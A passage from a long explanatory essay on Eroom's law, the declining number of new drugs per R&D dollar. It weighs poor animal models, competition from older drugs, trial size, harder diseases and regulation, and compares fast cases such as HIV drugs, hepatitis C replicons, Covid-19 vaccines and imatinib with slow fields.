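By contrast, much of the evidence for semaglutide came from people. Patients who took this GLP-1 drug for diabetes developed dementia less often than similar patients on other treatments. Novo Nordisk tested it in two trials, EVOKE and EVOKE+, with 3,808 participants in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. In November 2025 the company reported that the drug had improved some biological markers but had not slowed decline. Evidence from patients is not necessarily a good decision tool, because people who take a particular drug can differ from others in ways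 that researchers fail to measure, and a drug that lowers the risk of dementia might still do nothing once dementia has begun.

Companies have since pursued a wider range of targets. Cummings and colleagues counted 138 drugs in 182 Alzheimer's trials at the start of 2025. The drugs targeted inflammation, tau, metabolism and other processes as well as amyloid, and about a third were existing drugs for other conditions.

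### What two famous failures can show about the industry

The stroke and Alzheimer's cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often animal models mislead in general. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* also cites a study of 76 treatments from highly cited animal research. Human trials had confirmed 37% of them and contradicted 18%, and nobody had tested the rest in people, so about two-thirds of those tested had worked. That sample is biased toward successes, since scientists often cite an animal study because its treatment went on to succeed.

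The stroke trials cost too little to explain much of Eroom's law. At Sertkaya and colleagues' average of $89 million per candidate in Phase III, the 34 failed treatments would have cost about $3 billion over 24 years. Large companies spent about that much on R&D every three weeks in the mid-2000s, when their budgets totaled about $50 billion a year. Alzheimer's trials were longer and more expensive, but they were also a small part of total R&D spending.

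The two cases also do not show that predictive validity fell over time. Scientists developed the thread model in the 1980s and the amyloid mice in the 1990s, but neither replaced a better model of the same disease. Companies had no good way to choose a drug for either disease, and the new models gave them a reason to try developing one.

The cases do support Scannell and colleagues on a narrower point, that poor models stay in use for a long time. According to *Neuroprotection for Stroke*, the number of animal studies of neuroprotective drugs kept rising after the trials had failed. SPAN's results suggest that much of that work could have been more informative with the same rats if the experimenters had randomised them and concealed which treatment each one received.

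## Older drugs, regulators and harder diseases as rival explanations

Companies turned to diseases such as stroke and Alzheimer's partly because good, cheap drugs already existed for many easier problems. That shift would have lowered the number of drugs per dollar even if laboratory tests had stayed as good as before. Stricter regulation or a shrinking supply of useful discoveries would have had the same effect. Any of these could have produced Eroom's law even if high-throughput screening had worked as hoped, but they differ in when and where costs should have risen.

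### Competing with good old drugs

New drugs must compete with good, cheap older ones, which is known as the "better than the Beatles" problem. This competition first reduces the income from new drugs. It reduces approvals per dollar of R&D only if it leads companies to abandon drugs that would have worked, run larger trials to show small advantages, or move to diseases that have no good treatment.

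Scannell and his colleagues illustrated the problem in 2012 with stomach-acid drugs. The standard treatment was a proton pump inhibitor such as omeprazole, which disables the pump that releases acid into the stomach. Companies were developing potassium-competitive acid blockers, which stop the same pump in a different way and act faster. Scannell's group thought these newer drugs might have done very well a generation earlier but had little future against cheap generics.

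That was too pessimistic. One of them, tegoprazan, went on sale in South Korea in 2019 as K-CAB and became the country's top-selling gastrointestinal drug. Its total prescriptions there passed 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in April 2026, according to Herald Business' *K-CAB eyes FDA approval after dominating home market, expanding abroad*. Another, vonoprazan, won US approval for reflux disease in November 2023, as BioWorld reported. Phathom Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells it as Voquezna, had revenue of $84.7 million from July to September 2026, up 71% from a year earlier.

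Generics have still limited Voquezna's sales, which are running at about $340 million a year, whereas omeprazole sold roughly $6 billion a year at its peak around 2000. Patients paid cash for about a third of the quarter's Voquezna prescriptions. Phathom Pharmaceuticals argues that the drug is worth its list price because, in patients whose reflux has damaged the gullet, it costs an extra $28,402 for each year of healthy life gained compared with the older drugs. That figure comes from the company's own model, which assumes that better healing will prevent some cancers decades later.

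Effective older drugs also make trials more expensive. The Korean news article *HK이노엔 '케이캡', 내년 美서 허가받는 첫 K-신약 될까* (이, 2026) describes a trial in 1,250 patients with a damaged gullet. After eight weeks, 84.6% had healed on tegoprazan and 78% on lansoprazole, a proton pump inhibitor. A trial needs about 1,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If there were no older drug and 40% of patients healed untreated, about 30 patients would be enough to show that tegoprazan worked.

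For outcomes that doctors measure on a scale, such as blood pressure, the equivalent rule is

patients per group ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation between patients and d is the difference the trial has to detect. Because d is squared, half the effect needs four times the patients.

However, US law does not require a new drug to beat an old one to win approval. Sebela Pharmaceuticals (2026), which hopes to sell tegoprazan in the United States, compared it only with placebo in 783 adults whose reflux had not damaged the esophagus. The demand for an advantage over older drugs often comes from insurers and doctors instead.

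Companies also don't seem to abandon enough good drugs to explain much of the decline. Filipova and colleagues attributed about 23% of failures in trials to commercial or strategic decisions or to no stated reason. If ten of every hundred drugs reach approval, about 21 of the 90 failures fall into this group. If companies had continued with all 21, and these drugs had succeeded as often as the other 79, approvals would have risen by about 27%. On a logarithmic scale, that would offset about a third of one halving.

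Competition from older drugs is least convincing as an explanation in fields that lack good ones. Companies did badly in Alzheimer's disease and in protecting the brain after a stroke, where almost no effective treatments existed. They also did badly with antibiotics, which bacteria gradually make obsolete, although cheap generics still cure most infections. Older drugs can explain these failures only indirectly, by making other fields less attractive.

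### Larger and longer trials

The pivotal trials of diabetes drugs, which companies rely on for approval, grew from about 900 patients in 1993 to more than 4,000 in 2006, or 12% a year, according to the 2012 paper. Companies would have needed roughly the same overall increase to detect effects half as large.

Smaller effects are probably not the reason, though. Diabetes trials usually measure HbA1c, a blood marker of average sugar levels over about three months. If HbA1c varies between patients with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a trial of 128 people can detect a drop of half a point. Even 900 patients were far more than a trial would need to detect a drop of that size.

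Finding rare harms takes many more patients. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one person in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The growth in diabetes trials therefore seems to reflect demands for safety data, and for tests alongside other diabetes drugs, more than any weakness in the new drugs. Trials for other diseases may have grown less, because the demand for safety data is strongest for long-term treatments of common conditions such as diabetes.

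The average time from patent to launch in the European Union and the United States also rose, from 9.7 years in the 1990s to 13.9 years from 2000 onward, according to *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni, 2012). At an 11% cost of capital, the additional 4.2 years would raise the capitalized cost of the earliest spending by 55%. Eroom's law excludes the cost of capital, so the delay affects its ratio only through the extra money companies spend to keep projects running longer.

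### The move to harder diseases

*The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni, 2011) followed projects on more than 28,000 compounds investigated since 1990 and found that companies had increasingly concentrated on diseases where projects had a high risk of failure. The table gives some of the figures that Riccaboni presented in 2012. Its success rates are lower than those for drugs entering human trials, probably because many projects never reached that stage.

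| Disease area | Average chance of success | Average yearly sales of a branded drug ($ million) | Share of projects, 1990–1999 | Share of projects, 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 1.3% | 92.0 | 16.6% | 23.4% |
| Nervous system | 2.9% | 43.5 | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Infections | 3.9% | 82.4 | 18.9% | 18.4% |
| Digestion and metabolism | 4.5% | 14.8 | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Heart and circulation | 4.9% | 45.6 | 10.7% | 6.2% |
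| Urinary and reproductive system | 11.8% | 21.0 | 4.0% | 2.9% |

The drop in heart and circulation projects fits the "better than the Beatles" account, since doctors by then had cheap drugs for high blood pressure and, increasingly, for cholesterol. The rise in cancer projects is harder to explain commercially, because multiplying the chance of success by average sales gives about $1.2 million a year per cancer project, compared with $2.2 million per heart project. Companies may have expected cancer drug prices to keep rising, as they did.

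Scannell told Lubroth that high US prices for cancer drugs had since led companies to develop too many candidates against the same few targets. He suspected that this crowding had raised failure rates, though he had not seen a proper analysis. If he is right, the poor record of cancer drug development is partly due to companies' choice of targets, not just the difficulty of treating the disease.

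Riccaboni divided the change in output into three parts:

change in expected new drugs = change in the number of projects × change in success from moving between disease areas × change in success within areas

The product was about 0.48, so a year's projects from 2000–2004 should produce less than half as many new drugs as a year's projects from the 1990s. Riccaboni blamed the change in the mix of diseases and thought success rates would have held steady without it.

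The broad disease areas don't support such a strong claim. If each of the eleven areas in Riccaboni's full list had kept its average success rate and only its share of projects had changed, the overall success rate would have fallen from 4.5% to 4.2%. That 7% drop is about one year of Eroom's law. Narrower categories, which Riccaboni also used, could show a larger effect if companies moved from easier cancers to harder ones. But success may also have fallen among projects of the same kind, since he reported rising failure rates at every stage.

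Harder diseases may also need longer or more expensive trials, which a success rate does not measure. *The endless frontier?* (2020), by Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, extended the analysis to more than 50,000 projects from 1990 to 2017. It found that R&D productivity had recently increased, even though companies still favoured uncertain fields with large potential rewards.

### What stricter regulation cost

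Companies already had to prove that a drug was safe, and the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendment also required "adequate and well-controlled" studies showing that it worked. Under the new law, companies had to notify the FDA before testing a drug in people, and investigators generally had to get patients' consent. One new law should cause a single drop in productivity, so regulation could explain a steady decline over sixty years only if regulators had kept tightening the rules.

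The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. New chemical entities had averaged about 40 a year before the law and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relation between new drugs and market size to predict how many there would have been without the law, and attributed essentially the whole drop to the law. He calculated that patients lost about as much as they would have from a 5–10% tax on drugs, because the benefits of the missing drugs outweighed the money saved on useless ones.

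Critics, including Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins in 1975, objected to how Peltzman valued drugs. He inferred their value from what doctors prescribed, but the case for the law was that doctors often could not tell which drugs worked. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The drop in new drugs is also uncertain, because the FDA records that Munos used show fewer than half as many approvals before the law as Peltzman counted.

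A comparison with Britain avoids some of these problems. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas reported in 1978 that new drugs per research dollar had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. They estimated that the 1962 law had slightly more than doubled the cost of a new drug. That would explain a little over one of the 6.3 halvings in Eroom's law, which is a lot for a single cause. But productivity also fell steeply in Britain, which did not have the American law.

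### Testing in people early

Cost estimates may miss a slower effect of regulation. In the early 1950s the Swiss company Geigy had a family of compounds related to antihistamines, and the psychiatrist Roland Kuhn tried one as a sleeping drug. After chlorpromazine succeeded against psychosis, he tried Geigy's compounds on patients with schizophrenia. One of them, imipramine, did not help, but it made some patients agitated or elated. Kuhn then gave it to people with depression, many of whom improved within weeks, and imipramine became the first tricyclic antidepressant. In about five years, the family went through three rounds of human testing, with the results of each round guiding the next.

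No laboratory model of depression could have replaced those tests. But a historical investigation published in 2019 found that Kuhn had tested dozens of unapproved substances on more than a thousand patients, many of whom had not given informed consent. Scannell told Lubroth that most people would not want to return to treating patients as "experimental material".

Some countries now allow faster early trials while still requiring consent. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most first human trials and the company only has to notify the national regulator, so a trial can start within weeks of a complete application. In China, doctors can begin some early trials, especially of cell and gene therapies, with their hospital's approval before a company formally applies to the national regulator. Because the FDA has only 30 days to object to a first trial in the United States, much of the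 time that companies save abroad comes from preparing fewer animal studies and manufacturing records beforehand.

Cheaper early trials would save little money directly, because Phase I accounts for only about a tenth of the cash cost per approved drug that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated. Running early trials in Australia and China could help more if companies tested several related compounds in people and used the results to design the next ones, as Geigy did. A company gains much less from testing one finished candidate a few months sooner.

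### Loosening the rules, and reasons not to

The FDA has begun to relax some of its requirements. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace much animal testing with human cells, computer models and existing human data, starting with antibodies. Congress had already removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022. In December 2025 the agency proposed letting many antibody makers shorten or skip six-month studies in monkeys. Its leaders said in early 2026 that one pivotal trial with supporting evidence, instead of two, would become the default for approval.

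The last change is smaller than it sounds, since US law has allowed approval based on a single trial since 1997 and more than half of recent novel drugs relied on one. If every company had been running two equal Phase III trials and dropped one, the cost per approval would fall by about $77 million, or 15%, which would offset roughly two years of the cost growth described by Eroom's law.

Requiring one successful trial instead of two would produce more false positives. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has a one-in-40 chance of appearing to help in a single trial and a one-in-1,600 chance of doing so in two. Suppose one candidate in ten works, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. A fifth of the drugs that pass one trial would then be useless, compared with fewer than one in 100 of those that pass two. NXY-059 passed its first large stroke trial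 and failed the second, so it might have reached patients under a one-trial rule.

Companies lose little by dropping an animal test that barely predicts harm in people. But if a test does catch some toxic drugs, dropping it moves those failures into human trials, where they cost more and can injure volunteers.

Thalidomide is still the strongest argument for cautious regulation. It caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without better evidence. The number of approvals per dollar doesn't measure the harm prevented by keeping such a drug off the market.

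Strict rules can also lead companies to discover benefits. After a 2007 analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a serious risk to the heart, which often required trials with thousands of patients. A company seeking only to lower blood sugar might never have paid for such a trial. Later evidence weakened the case against rosiglitazone, but one of the required trials found that another drug, empagliflozin, reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38% in patients at high risk.

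The FDA introduced this requirement in 2008, shortly before approvals per dollar stopped falling. Diabetes drugs are a small part of the total, so the timing does not show that strict rules are harmless, but it is evidence against a simple link between stricter rules and fewer approvals per dollar.

### Whether the easy discoveries are gone

If chemists found the easiest drugs first, each new one should take more work. This "low-hanging fruit" argument differs from the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which existing drugs make undiscovered ones less valuable. If the easiest drugs have already been found, new ones would be harder to find even if the old ones were no longer sold.

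If the argument is circular, as Scannell and Bosley charge, it is hard to test on drugs alone. The 2012 paper also pointed out that approved drugs act on only a small fraction of potential target proteins, so companies have plenty left to try. Most of the untried proteins may have little to do with disease, however, which weakens this reply.

Obesity shows that a field's past failures can be a poor guide to how many good drugs remain to be found. In Riccaboni's data, obesity drugs were among the most prominent projects with high potential sales and a low chance of success. The GLP-1 drugs have since become the industry's largest commercial success.

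Comparing drugs with other fields avoids some of the circularity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing each field's progress by the research effort behind it, with spending adjusted for the rising pay of skilled workers. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in computer chips fell by about 6.8% a year, close to the rate of Eroom's law. It also fell in crop breeding and in the US economy as a whole.

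These comparisons depend on how one counts progress. Bloom and his colleagues treated each doubling of chip density as the same amount of progress, however many transistors it added. If they had counted transistors per research dollar, productivity would have appeared to rise sharply. For drugs they counted approvals, and found that productivity fell by about 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015. That is half the Eroom rate, partly because they adjusted spending for the growth in scientists' pay and included some years after the decline had stopped.

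Still, the FDA does not regulate chips or maize yields, so its rules cannot explain the decline in research productivity in those fields. The pattern is also not new. *The fall of the innovation empire and its possible rise* cites research showing that patent applications per technical worker fell between 1870 and 1940, even as total applications rose. A common cause seems likely, but it need not be a shortage of discoveries. If a field adds many researchers at once, they may duplicate one another's work, which would lower output per researcher even if much remained to be found.

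Riccaboni's 2012 paper describes another possibility, the "burden of knowledge". Scientists have to learn more before they can contribute anything new, so they specialise and work in larger teams, which are harder to manage. The number of inventors per drug patent rose, as did the number of research agreements between organisations. Specialisation and larger teams would make research more expensive even if the next discovery were no harder than the last, but teams may also have grown because companies had more money to spend.

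### How the causes feed one another

Nobody appears to have measured how much each cause contributed to Eroom's law. The 2012 paper gave no percentages for its four causes. Existing estimates cover different parts of the problem, such as the effect of one law in the 1960s or a change in the mix of projects after the 1990s, so they cannot simply be added.

Even with better data, each cause's share of the decline in productivity would depend on how the effects of several causes acting together were divided. If a company switches from high blood pressure to Alzheimer's disease because good generics already treat high blood pressure, its projects will probably fail more often. A study of those failures might attribute them to the disease or the experimental model, but the company would not have been working on Alzheimer's without the older drugs.

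Old drugs also affect regulators' decisions. If the FDA delays another acid blocker, patients can take omeprazole in the meantime. The FDA approved the first HIV drugs much faster, when many patients had no alternative and would have died waiting. Some of what looks like growing caution may therefore be a reasonable response to better existing treatment. High profits also mattered, because they allowed companies to afford the larger trials that regulators and insurers wanted.

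These causes are easier to separate when only one of them changes. Britain's looser rules in the 1960s came close to such a case, since companies there faced much the same science and many of the same older drugs. The FDA's move to one pivotal trial may be another. Cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial already, so if regulation is a large part of the cost, development should become cheaper mainly in the fields where companies used to run two.

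## Fields and firms where development ran faster

Some drugs reached patients within a few years of the first promising laboratory result, even as the industry average worsened. Their makers had the same regulator, the FDA, and hired from the same universities as other firms. Comparing fields therefore helps test the explanations for Eroom's law, although the fast fields usually had several advantages at once.

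### HIV

Zidovudine was a failed cancer drug from 1964. In February 1985, scientists at the US National Cancer Institute found that it protected human T cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, from the virus in culture. The first patient took it that July. Early in 1986, the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began a placebo-controlled trial in 282 people with AIDS or a related illness. The company stopped giving the placebo in September, when 19 of the 137 people on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on zidovudine. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987, 25 months after the test in cells.

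A smaller benefit would have taken much longer to prove. If zidovudine had only reduced deaths from 14% to 10%, a trial would have needed about 2,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The benefit did not last, because HIV becomes resistant to a single drug. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 infected people without symptoms received zidovudine either immediately or later. After three years, 92% of those treated immediately were alive, compared with 94% of the others. Yet CD4 counts, a measure of the T cells that HIV attacks, were consistently higher with immediate treatment. A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients, and the CD4 count was a poor one here.

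Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, was a better marker. It became central to testing protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to make infectious copies of itself. Scientists had worked out the enzyme's shape by 1989, which helped chemists design drugs to fit it, and tests in infected cells showed whether the drugs worked. In patients, viral load began to fall within days. In a Merck trial of 97 people, the virus was below the test's detection limit after 24 weeks in 90% of those who took indinavir with two older drugs, and in none of those who took only the older drugs. Merck's chemists had made indinavir in 1992, and the FDA approved it in March 1996 after a 42-day review.

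A 1992 rule called accelerated approval let the FDA approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, with proof of benefit required later. For protease inhibitors, that proof came quickly. In a trial of 1,090 people with advanced HIV disease, 22% of those who added ritonavir to their treatment died or developed a new AIDS illness, compared with 38% of those who added a placebo. The US death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997.

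### Hepatitis C

Scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could barely grow it in cells for the next ten years. Yields were so low, according to Scannell and colleagues, that researchers often could not tell newly copied viral RNA from the RNA they had put in. Companies could test compounds on isolated viral proteins, but such tests tend to be much worse than tests in cells at predicting whether a drug will work in patients.

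In 1999 Volker Lohmann and colleagues reported the first replicons, shortened viral genomes that copy themselves inside human liver cancer cells. Replicons lack the genes for the virus's outer parts, so they cannot form a complete virus. Some versions carry the gene for a firefly enzyme that makes a cell glow more brightly as copying increases. Replicons are less like a real infection than a whole virus is, but they gave chemists a strong, repeatable signal from the part of the infection they wanted to stop, which shows that a more realistic model is not always more predictive.

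Bristol Myers Squibb used replicons to find the family of compounds that led to daclatasvir. Daclatasvir acts on NS5A, a viral protein with no known enzyme activity, so there was no obvious way to find such a drug by screening compounds against the purified protein. A single dose reduced patients' viral load about 2,000-fold within a day.

Hepatitis C patients who have no detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment are nearly always cured, so trials could measure something very close to the final outcome. The older treatment, interferon and ribavirin for up to a year, cured a little under half of patients with the most common American strain. In a 2014 trial, 12 weeks of sofosbuvir and ledipasvir cured 99%. The FDA accepted comparisons with past cure rates, so some of the main trials needed no control group.

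Regulators approved the first drugs that act directly on the hepatitis C virus in 2011, 12 years after the first replicon. Sofosbuvir followed in 2013, six years after chemists first made it. Development was much faster than in the previous decade, when companies had no workable cell model, though still not especially fast. The disease, the regulator and the older treatment changed less around 1999 than the cell model did, so hepatitis C is probably the cleanest historical test of the argument about predictive validity. The test is imperfect because companies had also learned from HIV how to block viral enzymes.

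### Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genome of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. Moderna began its large trial on 27 July, as did Pfizer and BioNTech, which were developing a vaccine together. The FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December, 11 months after the genome's publication.

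Much of the research behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 predated the pandemic. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically altered RNA provokes less inflammation. Companies had developed fatty particles to carry RNA into cells, and in 2018 the FDA approved a drug that used them. Researchers studying the MERS coronavirus had shown how to hold the spike protein in the shape antibodies need to recognise. Counting from 2005, development took 15 years.

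Companies usually wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next. In 2020, Covid-19 vaccine developers overlapped the stages. Moderna began human tests before it had finished exposing vaccinated monkeys to the virus. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several vaccine candidates in people at once and combined Phases II and III in a single trial. Manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments had paid for the work or promised to buy the doses. The FDA reviewed data as they arrived, but it still required large trials and a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose.

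The pandemic also shortened the trials. A vaccine trial continues until enough people have fallen ill to compare the groups. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people and had 170 cases by mid-November, 162 of them in the placebo group, which implied 95% efficacy. Only about 0.9% of the placebo group had fallen ill. At a tenth of that infection rate, the same trial would have taken roughly ten times as long to reach 170 cases.

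Running stages in parallel saved time at the risk of wasting money, but it did not make any particular vaccine more likely to work. CureVac's RNA vaccine also used the spike protein, but its efficacy was only 48%, and the company withdrew it. The efficacy may have been low because CureVac had not chemically altered the RNA, though newer variants were also circulating during the trial. Merck dropped two vaccines of other kinds after early trials.

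Small-molecule drugs could be developed quickly too. Pfizer's chemists first made nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of Paxlovid, in July 2020, and the FDA authorised it 17 months later. Their work built on compounds that Pfizer had designed against the SARS virus in 2003. In unvaccinated people at high risk, early treatment reduced hospital admissions and deaths by 89%.

### Imatinib and the limits of cancer models

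Chronic myeloid leukaemia (CML) offered similar advantages, though it is not an infection. Nearly all patients have an abnormal chromosome in their leukaemia cells, which scientists first noticed in 1960. It joins two genes, which together produce an overactive enzyme called BCR-ABL. Chemists at Ciba-Geigy, now part of Novartis, made imatinib in 1992, and the oncologist Brian Druker found that it killed leukaemia cells from patients while sparing most normal ones.

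The first patient took imatinib in June 1998. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day, usually within about a month. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001 based on trials without control groups. A randomised trial of 1,106 patients later confirmed the benefit. After 18 months, doctors could no longer find the abnormal chromosome in 76% of patients on imatinib, compared with 15% on the older treatment.

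Imatinib spent six years in the laboratory and less than three in trials before approval. Part of the early delay came from the company's doubts about the drug's small market and from signs of liver damage in dogs.

Cancer researchers hoped to repeat this success in other tumours, but mostly could not. Scannell and colleagues attribute this to how closely laboratory models resemble different cancers. Early CML is close to an overgrowth of one kind of cell with a single cause, which a laboratory model can reproduce well. In the late phase, called blast crisis, the cells have become genetically varied and imatinib stops working. A patient can therefore move out of the model's domain of validity within a few years.

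The older cytotoxic drugs, which mainly kill dividing cells, worked best on fast-growing cancers like those used to find them. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Laboratory experiments often measured tumour growth over about 35 days, long enough for a tumour that doubles every four days to grow more than 400-fold, but for one that doubles every ten weeks to grow by only 41%, so fast-growing tumours were much more convenient to study. In patients with slow tumours, cytotoxic drugs can harm healthy tissues that divide quickly, such as bone marrow, more than they harm the tumour. Doctors had known since the 1960s that growth speed predicted how well these drugs worked.

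Most advanced tumours also contain several groups of cells with different mutations, so a drug that blocks one mutant protein leaves some of the cells alive. Scientists can graft human tumours into mice, but each graft is only two or three cubic millimetres, about a thousandth the size of a small operable tumour. A graft that small probably misses much of the tumour's variety, and many grafts never grow. In 2010 researchers engineered mice whose tumours had unstable chromosomes and so became more varied. In these mice, switching off the main cancer-driving gene lost most of its benefit. This is stronger evidence than a list of failed drugs, because adding one missing feature to the model changed its prediction.

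*Translating Gastric Cancer Genomics into Targeted Therapy*, a 2026 review, describes the same problem in stomach cancer, where several targeted drugs worked in animals but failed in late trials. It cites an estimate that about 5% of treatments that work in animals are approved.

Scannell's group suggests that companies without a good cancer model should spend less on animal tests of efficacy. European and American regulators already allow the first human trials of a cancer drug with little evidence of efficacy from animals, if the company has adequate safety data.

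### Features the fast cases shared

The table compares the fast cases with three fields that had some of the same advantages.

| Case | Valid laboratory model | Fast readout in people | Large effect | Permissive regulator | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zidovudine for HIV | Partly: infected cells, but no guide to lasting benefit | Yes: deaths within months | Yes, at first | Yes | 2 years from cell test to approval |
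| HIV protease inhibitors | Yes: infected cells | Yes: viral load within days | Yes, in combination | Yes | Under 7 years from the enzyme's structure to first approval |
| Hepatitis C drugs | Yes: replicons | Yes: viral load within a day | Yes: up to 99% cured | Yes | 12 years from first replicon to first approval |
| Imatinib for CML | Yes: patients' leukaemia cells | Yes: blood counts within weeks | Yes | Yes | 9 years from first synthesis to approval |
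| Covid-19 RNA vaccines | Yes: antibodies and protection in monkeys | Yes: infections within months | Yes: about 95% efficacy | Yes | 11 months from genome to authorisation |
| HIV vaccines | No | No: infections accumulate slowly | No: 31% efficacy at best | Partly | No vaccine after 40 years |
| Huntington's disease | Partly: animals with the faulty gene | No: slow decline | No | Partly | No drug that slows it in the 30 years after the gene's discovery |
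| Antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria | Yes: infected mice | Yes: days | Yes, compared with no treatment | Partly | About 50 years without a new class |

The first five cases are in the table because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often projects with the same features succeed. A company learns whether a drug's effect is large only after testing it. The columns are also not independent, because the FDA is more willing to accept a small trial when the disease is deadly, no other treatment works and the early results are striking.

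A trial can be fast even when the drug's effect is modest. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial found within about three months that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19 from 25.7% to 22.9%. It could detect this benefit so quickly because it compared more than 6,000 patients and counted deaths within 28 days.

Slow fields are more useful for telling the explanations apart. HIV vaccine research had public money, experienced laboratories and an obvious need, but nobody knew which immune response would protect people, and no animal test reliably predicted protection. A trial in Thailand with more than 16,000 volunteers reported 31% efficacy in 2009, but a later trial of a similar vaccine in South Africa found no efficacy.

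Huntington's disease has a single known genetic cause, identified in 1993. The drug tominersen lowered the harmful protein in patients' spinal fluid, as intended, but its makers stopped dosing in the main trial in 2021 after an unfavourable review of the data. The protein level was quick to measure but did not predict whether patients would benefit.

Antibiotics are the strongest counterexample to the idea that a good disease model is enough to speed up drug development. Infected mice are a good model and patients recover or worsen within days, but few compounds could get into Gram-negative bacteria. Companies also struggled to make money because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in 2019, less than a year after the FDA approved its new antibiotic.

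Competition from effective older drugs was weak in all five fast cases, which fits the "better than the Beatles" explanation. But it was just as weak in Huntington's disease, stroke and Alzheimer's disease.

### Success rates across 15,000 combinations

A wider sample reduces the bias from choosing famous successes. Shih, Zhang and Aronov (2018), in *Drug discovery effectiveness from the standpoint of therapeutic mechanisms and indications*, sorted 22,587 projects from 1996 to 2016 into 15,101 pairs, each made up of a drug mechanism and a disease. In 10,480 of the pairs, at least one project had succeeded or stopped. Only 23% of those had a success, defined as a drug that had at least reached the stage of applying for approval.

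Success rates varied greatly even within one disease. For hepatitis C, six of 19 completed projects targeting the virus's protease succeeded, but only two of 49 targeting its polymerase, the enzyme that sofosbuvir blocks. Shih and colleagues attribute the polymerase failures mainly to toxicity and resistance. Replicon tests can show that a compound stops the virus, but not that it will damage a patient's heart, as one polymerase drug apparently did in 2012. Some companies probably also gave up once a rival's drug could cure nearly everyone. The field moved quickly partly because so many companies tried at once, but 47 polymerase projects were abandoned. Fast development can therefore still be expensive, and Eroom's law measures only the cost.

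High blood pressure had good animal models, but of 24 projects on renin, an enzyme that helps raise blood pressure, only one succeeded. Most of the compounds either did not reach the blood in large enough amounts or did not last long enough there. Of 15 projects on CCR5, the protein that maraviroc blocks to keep HIV out of cells, only one succeeded.

Drugs aimed at a microbe's own molecules did best overall. Among the 100 most tested mechanisms, they succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 15–30% for most kinds of human target. The database exaggerates this advantage because it often counts an antibiotic separately for each bacterium it kills. Still, researchers can be certain that a target in a virus or bacterium matters to the disease it causes, but they often have to guess which human molecules matter in other diseases.

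Companies also repeated failures. They abandoned 28 projects on ACAT inhibitors for clogged arteries and 26 on drugs to reduce amyloid production in Alzheimer's disease, without a success in either group. Among pairs of drug mechanism and disease with at least five failures and no success, cancer accounted for 30% and disorders of the brain and mind for 19%. Several companies may have started at the same time from the same published evidence, so these projects did not necessarily all ignore earlier warnings.

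Better laboratory tests reduced one cause of failure. Shih and colleagues cite figures showing that poor absorption or rapid breakdown in the body caused about 40% of failures in 1991 and about 10% in 2000. They credit tests that predicted these problems earlier. Overall success rates did not rise, although this improvement should have noticeably increased approvals. For example, if 90 of every 100 drugs fail, 36 of them for this reason, repairing all 36 would raise approvals by more than half, assuming they then succeeded as often as the other 64. Other causes of failure must therefore have grown, or many of the repaired drugs had further faults. Lack of efficacy still accounted for 50–60% of failures in Phases II and III between 2008 and 2015.

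### Genetic evidence for targets

Researchers can use human genetics to check a target before anyone makes a drug. A person born with a less active version of a gene has, in effect, taken a weak drug against its protein for life. PCSK9, a protein that keeps cholesterol in the blood, is the best-known example. Scientists linked its gene to high cholesterol in 2003. By 2006 they had found that some people with an inactive copy had much less heart disease, and in 2015 the FDA approved two antibodies that block the protein.

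*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls this success an outlier but reports that the wider pattern also favours genetics. Matthew Nelson and colleagues estimated in 2015 that genetic support for a target could double a drug's chance of getting through trials. King, Davis and Degner (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* and confirmed the doubling where it was clear which gene was responsible.

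The largest of these studies, by Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, covered 29,476 combinations of target and disease. It used the measure

relative success = chance of success with genetic support ÷ chance of success without it

Drug programs supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to launch as programs without it, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene. The advantage was usually greatest in Phases II and III, where companies find out whether a drug works, and smallest in Phase I.

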